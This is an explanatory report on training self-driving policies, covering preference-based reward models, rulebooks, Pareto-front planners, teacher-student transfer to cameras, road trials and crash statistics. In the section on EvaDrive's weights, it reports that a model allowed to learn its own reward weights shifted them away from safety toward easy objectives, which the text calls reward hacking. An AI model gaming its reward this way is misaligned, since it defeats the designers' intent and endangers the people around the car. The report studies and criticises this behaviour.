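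A common way to choose among these rewards is to assume that people pick better drives more often, but not always. The probability of a drive $\tau$ is then

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}}$$

where the sum covers all the drives the person could have chosen. If nine drivers in ten slow down and the tenth doesn't, slowing down must be worth $\ln 9 = 2.2$ points more. This gives a definite number, but it depends on the assumption about why the tenth driver didn't slow. If that driver simply missed the sign, the calculation treats a mistake as a preference for speed.

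### Learning from people's ratings

A reward model learns from comparisons instead. People watch pairs of clips, and a network learns to give each clip a score $R$ so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. REvolve's ratings apply only to the drivers that people compared, but a reward model can score new driving. Reinforcement learning can therefore use its output as the reward.

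Suppose 60% of raters prefer a brisk merge and 40% prefer a gentle one. The model learns to score the brisk merge $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ points higher. A policy trained to maximise this score will merge briskly every time, even though 40% of raters preferred the gentle merge. Such disagreement is common. In the Gran Turismo experiment, people who knew the game well still disagreed about more than a fifth of the pairs. *EvaDrive* (Jiao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) cites this kind of inconsistency as a reason not to train planners on pairwise rankings.

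Jiao and colleagues' comparison includes TrajHF, a 2025 planner that learned from human feedback. Its developers took a model that generates paths and fine-tuned it on people's preferences with reinforcement learning. The comparison lists its NAVSIM score as 94.0 out of 100, against 88.1 for DiffusionDrive. The 94.0 is doubtful, because the same table gives TrajHF the same five component scores as a version of another planner, DriveSuprim, whose total is 93.5. NAVSIM also doesn't measure whether people like the driving, which was the point of using their feedback.

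Hazra and colleagues argue that a reward model needs far more data than the 1,400 comparisons that REvolve used. They cite a collection of 650,000 video clips for recognising human actions, but that is a different task, so the figure is weak evidence of how many comparisons a driving model needs. Their other objection seems stronger. A policy can exploit errors in a reward model just as it exploits loopholes in a written reward, but nobody can find the model's errors by reading a few lines of code.

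### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how they specify the behaviour of self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule measures how badly a drive violates it, for example by how many metres the car travels while over a line. In the simplest case, where every rule has its own rank, the car compares two drives on the most important rule and considers the next rule only if they tie.

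Suppose a van has broken down in a narrow street with a solid centre line, and the oncoming lane is empty. The rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions, leave one metre of clearance, stay on the correct side of the line and arrive on time.

| Option | Collisions | Missing clearance | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0.6 m | 0 m | 0 minutes |
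| Cross the line and pass | 0 | 0 m | 25 m | 0 minutes |
| Wait for a tow truck | 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 40 minutes |

All three options tie on collisions. The clearance rule eliminates squeezing past, and the line rule eliminates crossing, so the car waits for 40 minutes behind a van it could have passed safely. It would wait however long the van stayed there, because no delay can outweigh even one metre over the line. If the designer moves punctuality above the line rule, the car will cross solid lines to save a second.

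The designer could add an exception for stationary vehicles, as some countries' traffic rules do, but would then have to define which vehicles count as stationary, since a van waiting at a red light shouldn't. The designer could instead add a rule against delays of more than three minutes and rank it above the line rule. The car then waits for up to three minutes and crosses if the van hasn't moved. This works well, but it brings back an exchange rate, because the designer has decided how much waiting justifies crossing the line.

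Safety needs a threshold too. If the top rule measured the exact probability of a crash, the car would accept an hour's delay to reduce that probability by one in a billion, and it would probably never drive at all.

A strict ranking is also awkward for reinforcement learning, which needs a single number. A designer can imitate the ranking with very large weights. If the penalty for delay is 1 point per minute and delay could reach 1,000 minutes, the penalty for each metre over the line has to be more than 1,000 points, and each more important rule needs a larger weight still. Penalties this large can teach a beginner to stay parked, as in the example with the 829,000-point crash.

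Rulebooks don't require a complete ranking, however. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), two rules can also have equal priority or be incomparable, meaning neither outranks the other. If the line and punctuality rules are incomparable, the rulebook rules out squeezing past but doesn't rank crossing against waiting.

### Keeping the objectives separate

Multi-objective methods start from this kind of undecided result. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The plans that no other plan dominates form the Pareto front.

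Keeping the front can preserve options that a weighted sum would never choose. Suppose a car at a junction can wait, creep forward or go, with these invented scores:

| Plan | Safety margin | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Creep forward | 4 | 4 |
| Go | 0 | 10 |

No plan dominates another. With weights that add up to 1, creeping forward always scores 4, while the better of the other two plans scores at least 5. A weighted sum therefore never selects this compromise.

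EvaDrive, which Jiao and colleagues developed with the carmaker Xiaomi, uses the Pareto front to search for a path:

1. A planner network proposes 64 paths from the images of three cameras.
2. A critic network gives each path separate scores for objectives such as safety, progress and comfort.
3. The system keeps the paths that no other path dominates and samples some of them, favouring those that differ most from the rest.
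4. The planner uses these as guides to propose 64 new paths.

By default, EvaDrive runs two rounds, which take 69 milliseconds, and then selects one path. Its evolutionary part is selecting and varying paths during each decision, not breeding networks as neuroevolution does. The score fell from 94.9 with two rounds to 93.6 with four, while the average size of the front shrank from 8.5 paths to 3.2.

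The adversarial part takes place in training. The planner and the critic take turns to learn, five passes through the data at a time, with opposite aims:

$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i} w_i\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{planner}}\big[r^{(i)}_\phi\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[r^{(i)}_\phi\big]\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the planner and the critic, $r^{(i)}_\phi$ is the critic's score for objective $i$, and $w_i$ is that objective's importance. The critic learns to score recorded expert drives above the planner's, and the planner learns to match the experts' scores. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, since the critic infers from demonstrations what to reward. The critic also learns from the simulator's measurements, which limits how far its scores can drift.

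EvaDrive scored 94.9 on NAVSIM, and most of its gains came from two changes. Adding the separate reward scores raised the result from 88.1 to 91.7, and a second round of proposals raised it to 93.7. Selecting guides from the Pareto front then added 0.5 points, and adversarial training added 0.7. Jiao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the last two gains could be due to chance.

EvaDrive's results on other tests are mixed. On Bench2Drive, it completed 40% of routes successfully, compared with 35% for the best earlier planner in the table, but their driving scores were almost equal. On the second version of NAVSIM, it had the highest total of the planners listed, but it scored only 56 on extended comfort, compared with 71 to 87 for the other planners and 90 for the human drives. Zhu and colleagues found a similar loss of smoothness in planners trained on the score from NAVSIM's first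 version.

### Someone still has to choose

Jiao and colleagues describe EvaDrive as free of scalarization, which means combining several objectives into one number. That is true of the step that builds the front, but the training formula adds up the objectives with weights $w_i$ that the researchers set by hand. They tried several settings:

| Weights | Free of at-fault collisions | Progress | NAVSIM score |
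|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 99.1 | 87.2 | 93.5 |
| Balanced | 98.9 | 91.9 | 94.2 |
| Aggressive | 98.7 | 93.3 | 94.9 |
| Learned by the model | 89.3 | 76.5 | 87.2 |

When the model could learn its own reward weights, it shifted them towards objectives that were easy to improve and neglected harder ones such as safety. This is a form of reward hacking in which the model changes the reward itself instead of exploiting a loophole in it.

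The headline score of 94.9 comes from the aggressive setting, which gives safety a weight of only 0.1 and efficiency 0.4. That setting came first because NAVSIM's formula rewards the extra progress more than it penalises the extra collisions. A different benchmark formula could have put the conservative setting first. The difference in collisions is uncertain, since the paper's main results list the same collision score, 98.9, for both settings.

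A Pareto front doesn't exclude dangerous plans either. A plan that hits a pedestrian stays on the front if no other plan makes as much progress. Designers therefore need to rule out plans that fall below a minimum standard of safety before they compare the rest, like the top rule of a rulebook. They could then let passengers choose among the remaining plans, or set the weights after training, as Gigaflow's reward conditioning allows. But a passenger who asks for a faster ride exposes cyclists and other drivers to more risk, so the passenger's preference alone can't determine how the car should drive.

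## How close are these methods to cars on public roads?

In September 2026, engineers at the carmaker Xiaomi reported that a driver trained partly by self-play had controlled a small fleet of cars in real traffic. It is the only self-taught driver described so far with a reported road trial. The evolved policies drove only in games and simulators. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, the Tartu team still describes a real car as its longer-term goal. Other groups have taken smaller steps, such as replacing the simulator's exact positions with camera images.

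### What changes outside the simulator

Most self-play policies receive exact positions and speeds. A real car has to estimate them, and small errors can matter a lot. Suppose a parked van stands ahead and each measurement of its position is off by about 20 cm. Two measurements taken a tenth of a second apart then give a speed that is wrong by about

$$\frac{0.2 \times \sqrt{2}}{0.1} = 2.8 \text{ m/s}$$

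so the van may seem to be moving at 10 km/h. If the measurements are 0.8 seconds apart, the error falls to about 0.35 m/s. DriveRL, Xiaomi's planner, receives five snapshots of the traffic that span 0.8 seconds, which gives it a way to smooth out such errors. A policy that sees only the present moment has to trust the speed it is given.

Worse input can also make a driver look safer than it is. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) trained policies on an exact overhead view of the scene, then switched them to a degraded view closer to what a car's perception would supply. One policy's collision rate dropped sharply after the switch, to between 31% and 48%. But that policy also drove far more cautiously and covered much less distance, which explains part of the drop.

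The car's mechanics also differ from the simulator's. Brakes and steering take time to respond, and Xiaomi's simulator imitates this with a time constant of 0.2 seconds for acceleration, which means the car makes about 63% of a commanded change in that time. At 15 m/s, the car travels three metres in 0.2 seconds, so a policy trained with instant responses would brake too late.

The right values vary with the vehicle, its load and the road surface, so developers usually randomise them in training. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies each car's handling in the same way as TerraZero and gives its policy the random factors as input. Someone would therefore have to measure or estimate a real car's values before the policy could drive it.

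People are harder to randomise because no short list of coefficients describes how they behave. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play on maps of the city where the car will drive. A map shows the layout of junctions but not local driving customs, so the AI driver still needs another way to learn those.

### Learning to drive before learning to see

Self-play on realistic images is too slow because rendering the images and processing each one with a large vision network takes so much computing. Several groups therefore train a teacher model on exact positions, where practice takes little computing, and then transfer its skill to a student model that uses cameras.

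TerraTransfer, published in June 2026, comes from Applied Intuition, the company behind TerraZero. It works like this:

1. Train the teacher by self-play in TerraZero for 96 hours on 16 graphics processors, or over 2.4 billion km of driving. The roads come from nuPlan's maps, but the starting positions and destinations do not come from recordings.
2. Freeze the teacher and take 1.83 million moments from nuPlan's recordings, about 51 hours in total. Each pairs a camera image with a description of where everything was.
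3. Train a vision network for ten hours on eight processors, so that the frozen policy acts on the image as it would on the description.

Xiong and colleagues train the vision network to predict the teacher's summary of a scene, rather than to find every vehicle and lane and give the teacher that list. They do this because the teacher compresses its own list anyway. It summarises the road in 64 numbers and the surrounding road users in another 64, and many different scenes produce the same summary.

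Even those 64 numbers are largely redundant. For the road, nine combinations of them account for 80% of the variation, and for other road users, 13 do. The training loss therefore has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{struct}}$$

The first part compares the two drivers' action probabilities, using the measure that Cornelisse and colleagues used to keep a policy close to human driving. The second compares how the two networks group scenes, using only the important combinations. If the teacher's summaries of two junctions have a similarity of 0.9 and the student's have 0.5, the pair adds $(0.9 - 0.5)^2 = 0.16$ to the error before averaging. The student should learn to treat the same scenes as alike, but it doesn't have to reproduce the teacher's exact numbers.

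Xiong and colleagues tested the student in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that turns recorded streets into photorealistic 3D scenes. The student scored 0.490 on 88 scenes, while the best earlier camera-based planner in the comparison scored 0.452. A lead this small may be chance, since the student scored lower when it trained on 80% of the images (0.445) than when it trained on 60% (0.461).

Even the teacher, which received exact positions, scored only 0.520. Better vision could therefore add little on this test unless the driving also improved. Some of the hardest scenes may be unfair, because they contain cars that deliberately hit the learner, sometimes after passing through other vehicles.

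TerraTransfer's limits come mostly from its simulator. The teacher learns from boxes, which don't show brake lights or hand signals, so it can't teach the student how to respond to them. Xiong and colleagues also mention limited practice with pedestrians and cyclists, and incomplete support for traffic lights. They plan to add some of the missing skills by training on real data. The paper's main results come from simulation, with no trial in a vehicle.

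### Letting the student make its own mistakes

TerraTransfer's student trains on moments from recorded drives, so it may see few examples of a car that has already drifted out of position. Luke Rowe, Roger Girgis and colleagues address this in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* with Gigapixel, a simulator that draws a simple world of boxes and lines. It runs 50,000 agent-steps per second on one graphics processor, far fewer than simulators that don't produce images.

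In self-play DAgger, the student drives every car. If the student drifts 30 centimetres to the left, the simulator copies the situation and the teacher drives on from there. The student then learns to follow the teacher's path back. This deals with the drift that affects behaviour cloning, because the training examples come from the student's own errors. Every car in the scene also supplies examples, including examples of near misses, which are rare in recordings of human driving.

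At this point, the student has been trained only on simulated images that show vehicles as boxes. The team therefore freezes the part of the network that plans and retrains the part that processes images, using pairs of real and simulated images of the same scene. The planner should then receive similar information from a photograph of a van and from a drawing of a box.

On HUGSIM, Gigapixel's self-play training clearly helped the simpler version of the DrivoR planner, which scored 20.7 out of 100 when trained to match human paths and 33.2 with self-play. The gain was small for the more complex version, which compares several possible paths. Its score rose from 35.7 to 38.5.

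### DriveZero's camera-based driver

*DriveZero* also separates driving from seeing. Its teacher, DriveRL, started with random weights and practised in 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 graphics processors. It trained for about 21 hours, and the published settings imply about 52 billion steps of 0.2 seconds, or 330 years of driving.

For the student's vision, the Xiaomi team trained one network to reproduce the internal features of four existing vision models with different strengths, such as outlining objects or judging depth. This training requires no labelled images, so the team could combine driving scenes with ordinary pictures from the web.

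The student, also called DriveZero, uses four cameras and proposes 64 paths. At each of about 100,000 recorded moments, the teacher uses exact positions to drive on for four seconds, and the student learns from the proposal closest to the teacher's path. A second output learns to score the proposals so the student can choose one without the teacher. Unlike Gigapixel's student, DriveZero's student never drives during training.

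On NAVSIM, DriveZero scored 94.8 out of 100, the same as the human drivers, who lost points mainly for slow progress. DriveZero-Scale, a version trained on another 237,000 simulated scenes, scored 95.3. But DriveZero's second output learns to predict the components of the NAVSIM score, and DriveZero picks the path with the highest predicted score. Zhu and colleagues showed the risks of training on this score, so matching people on it isn't good evidence of human-level driving.

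A smaller experiment compared different sets of paths for the student to copy. The student scored 93.92 when it learned from human paths and 93.61 when it learned from DriveRL's. Its score rose to 94.41 only when the team also had DriveRL drive to other destinations from the same starting points. In this test, DriveRL's paths to the recorded destination were no better than the human ones. Its advantage was that it could demonstrate routes the recorded person didn't take, such as a left turn at a junction where the person went straight on.

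HUGSIM is a more independent test, since the team didn't train the student for it. These are the driving scores that the Xiaomi team lists, out of 100:

| Planner | What it learned to follow | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Human drivers | 64.9 | 45.8 | 20.6 | 6.6 | 32.7 |
| DrivoR, with simulated scenes | Human drivers | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
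| Gigapixel | Self-play teacher | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |
| DriveZero | DriveRL | 78.5 | 47.2 | 16.0 | 28.7 | 39.4 |
| DriveZero-Scale | DriveRL | 81.9 | 60.5 | 24.7 | 27.6 | 46.6 |

TerraTransfer isn't in the table because Xiong and colleagues used only some of the scenes and changed two parts of the score.

Without the extra simulated scenes, DriveZero was less than a point ahead of Gigapixel. Adding them raised DriveZero's score by 7.2 points, but DrivoR's by only 2.4. The Xiaomi team says the gain was larger because DriveRL can supply sensible paths in unusual scenes, which makes those scenes more useful for training. This is plausible, and the scenes may also make up for the student's lack of practice in recovering from its own errors. But DriveZero and DrivoR also have different vision networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the teacher's contribution.

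DriveZero-Scale completes an average of 54.5% of its route in the HUGSIM tests, and 34.6% in the hard scenes. The tests are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't predict how often the driver would fail on an ordinary street, but they suggest that camera-based drivers of this kind still need a lot of improvement.

### Xiaomi's trial in traffic

Xiaomi's cars ran DriveRL, the teacher, rather than the camera-only student. DriveRL did not learn by copying human driving, although recorded drives supplied its starting scenes and destinations. On the road, separate programs detected objects, built a local map and chose the route, and DriveRL used their output to control the car.

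The team prepared DriveRL for imperfect perception by mixing recorded output from the cars' own sensors into its training data. If the detector sometimes loses a cyclist for half a second, for example, the policy can encounter that fault in training before facing it on the road. The team also randomised many features of the simulation.

Of the examples in this report, this one comes closest to a public-road car that learned by self-play. But copies of its driving policy made up only part of the traffic it trained in, and it learned perception through other kinds of training.

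The evidence for how well the policy drove is a description and a video from a crowded city road. *DriveZero* gives no distance, number of interventions or crash count, and doesn't say how the team chose the video. The trial shows that the policy could control a real car in dense traffic for at least a while, but not how it compares with human drivers or other planners.

Those missing figures matter partly because the published reward is lenient. Over a 22-second training drive, DriveRL can earn up to 1 point for careful driving and another 0.5 for reaching its goal, and it loses 1 for a collision, which ends the drive. If a stationary car keeps full marks for careful driving, it earns 1 point. Without discounting, a car that crashed halfway through slightly fewer than a quarter of its drives, but otherwise drove perfectly, would still earn more on average. The policy may drive far more safely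 than this, as Gigaflow did, but only measurements can confirm it. The version in the cars may also have used different reward settings.

### Practising in reconstructed streets

Another approach is to train the camera-based network in a simulation that looks realistic. *REAP* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to teach a car to park, notes that CARLA's artificial appearance makes direct transfer to a real car difficult. It instead uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a real scene as a large collection of soft coloured blobs. A computer can quickly draw those blobs from a new position, so a car that turns half a metre earlier than the recorded one gets a matching image.

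In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this to city driving at the Chinese company Horizon Robotics. They first trained a network's perception and then its planning on 2,000 hours of expert driving. They then picked and reconstructed 4,305 risky moments in dense traffic. The network practised with PPO in 3,968 of these scenes, and the team kept the other 337 for testing.

The reward consists only of penalties. The car loses points for hitting a moving or stationary object, and for straying too far from the human driver's position or heading. Any of these also ends the drive, partly because the images become unreliable away from the recorded path. The car can therefore practise small corrections, but not wide detours from the human driver's route.

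RAD alternated between learning from the reward and copying people. The collision rates in the 337 test scenes show how the mixture affected it:

| Training after the first two stages | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|
| Copying people only | 22.9% |
| Reward only | 14.3% |
| Two reward steps for each copying step | 13.7% |
| Four reward steps for each copying step | 8.9% |
| Eight reward steps for each copying step | 12.5% |

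The best mixture, 4:1, had 30 collisions, compared with 91 for the best earlier imitation planner and 77 for RAD's own network when it only copied people. The second comparison is fairer because it uses the same network. It is less certain that 4:1 is better than the ratios next to it in the table, because the difference is only 12 to 16 scenes and the researchers chose the ratio by its score on these same scenes.

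The other road users in RAD follow their recordings and never react, which affects both what the car learns and how it is tested. When another vehicle is about to hit the car from behind, one part of RAD's training encourages the car to speed up. A real driver behind would usually brake, so the car may learn this habit partly because the recorded traffic can't. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the traffic doesn't react and that the reconstructions show pedestrians and dark streets poorly.

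Reconstruction has also been slow. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) reports that optimising a separate model for each ten-second clip takes about four hours, while its own system takes about ten seconds. Reconstructing a collection the size of RAD's on one machine would take almost two years with the slower method and 12 hours with the faster one. Faster reconstruction would make larger training runs possible, but the people in the scenes still wouldn't react to the AI driver.

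### Adding a reward to human driving

RAD belongs to a third group of methods, which further train a driver that has already learned from people. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this stage post-training and defines its aim as good closed-loop behaviour instead of a close fit to recorded data.

In 2023, Yiren Lu, Justin Fu and colleagues presented *Imitation Is Not Enough*, an early example from Waymo. Their method, BC-SAC, combines behaviour cloning with soft actor-critic, the kind of reinforcement learning that Gran Turismo Sophy used. According to the *DriveZero* team, the method trained on real driving logs to make imitation more robust in safety-critical scenes.

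Learning by imitation and learning by reward complement each other. Suppose one recorded scene in 1,000 contains a near miss. A network that copies people perfectly in the other 999 scores very well on imitation, on average, even if it would crash in that one. With a reward of 1 for each good drive and −2,000 for a crash, that single crash lowers the network's average return from 1 to about −1. The reward therefore makes the rare scene matter, while imitation teaches thousands of ordinary habits that nobody has written into the reward.

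*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed which part of the system learns from the reward. One network, trained on human driving, proposes many paths, and a second ranks them. A single number, such as a collision penalty, gives little information about how to reshape every point of a path. It is easier to use that number to teach the second network which paths tend to end well. The first network then learns from the results too, but only by adjusting the car's speed along the path.

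They also replaced most image rendering with a shortcut called BEV-Warp. The car's perception network turns the recorded images into an overhead map of features. If the simulated car is one metre to the left of the recorded one, the simulator shifts this map one metre to the right. This takes much less computation than drawing new images, but it can't show anything the original cameras didn't capture. The recorded traffic is part of the map, so it can't respond to the learner.

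Gao and colleagues report that, in simulation, RAD-2 had 56% fewer collisions than strong planners that generate paths in a similar way but learn only from people. They also tested it in real cars and report that it felt safer and drove more smoothly in complex city traffic. Perceived safety is useful to measure because passengers may refuse a car that frightens them, but it isn't a crash rate, since a car could feel smooth until it makes a rare mistake.

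Companies have also started to put reinforcement learning into products. *Xiaomi EV reveals next-generation driver assistance with 'World Model'* (McDee, 2025) describes an upgrade to Xiaomi's driver-assistance system, Hyper Autonomous Driving. The earlier version had learned from ten million video clips of human driving, and the upgrade added reinforcement learning and a world model, which predicts what will happen next. According to the trade site EVMagz, Xiaomi says the new version accelerates more smoothly and changes lanes more decisively, but is still an assistance feature that requires drivers to stay attentive.

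The company reported these improvements for the upgrade as a whole, so even if they are all real, we can't tell how much came from the reward, the world model or better data. The system also first learned from people, so the results aren't evidence that self-play works alone.

### Wayve's reward from the safety driver

In 2018, the British company Wayve avoided the simulator problem by training a car on a real road. The reward was the distance the car drove before the safety driver intervened. Training therefore included real tyres, light and delays from the start. The designers didn't have to write a penalty for every possible mistake, because the safety driver decided when the car had gone wrong.

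This reward counts only distance, so a car that crawls at walking pace earns as much per kilometre as one that keeps up with traffic. It also depends on when the safety driver decides to take over. One driver might do so when the wheels are 50 cm from the kerb and another at 20 cm, so the policy would get different rewards for the same steering.

The bigger difficulty is that corrections become rarer as the car improves. A beginner that needs help every 100 metres gets ten corrections per kilometre. A better driver that needs help once every 1,000 km and covers 240 km a day would get one about every four days, and each could involve a dangerous situation. This is why large-scale trial and error is done in simulation, even though the road is more realistic.

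Interventions remain useful for training a driver that is already competent. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* cites a 2026 method that improves a driving model with takeover data, recorded when a person takes control. The car can then learn from mistakes that never occurred in its simulator, without having to learn basic steering in traffic.

### Why crash records cannot identify the best training method

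A crash record reflects the whole vehicle and the conditions in which it drove, including its sensors, its planner, any emergency braking system, the roads it is allowed to use and the person who supervises it. If a Waymo car avoids a pedestrian, a detector trained with evolutionary selection may have helped, but so may the planner and the brakes.

Human supervision can hide large differences in safety between planners. Suppose planner A would crash once every 10,000 km unsupervised, and an attentive driver prevents 99 crashes in 100. The car then crashes once every million km. Planner B would crash once every 100,000 km unsupervised, but its driver has come to trust it and prevents only nine crashes in ten. That car also crashes once every million km, although planner B is ten times as safe on its own.

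Even a record without any crashes can mean little if the distance is short. To show with 95% confidence that a car does better than the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, a developer would need about

$$-\ln(0.05) \times 829{,}000 \approx 2.5 \text{ million km}$$

without such a crash. Ten cars that each drive 200 km a day would take about three and a half years. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, since a new version might be more or less safe than the old one.

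Attributing a lower crash rate to a training method would take a stricter experiment. The developer would have to test two planners that differ only in how they were trained, using the same kind of car, the same roads and the same supervision. Suppose the old method leads to one crash per 829,000 km and the new one halves that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version would have to drive about 39 million km, which would take the ten cars in the example more than 50 years for each version.

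Safety drivers take over from the car more often than it crashes, so developers can compare two versions of an AI driver much sooner by counting these interventions than by counting crashes. But an intervention may prevent a crash, or it may only reflect a nervous safety driver. A fair comparison would therefore need safety drivers who don't know which version is driving, and a review of what the car would probably have done if they had not taken over.
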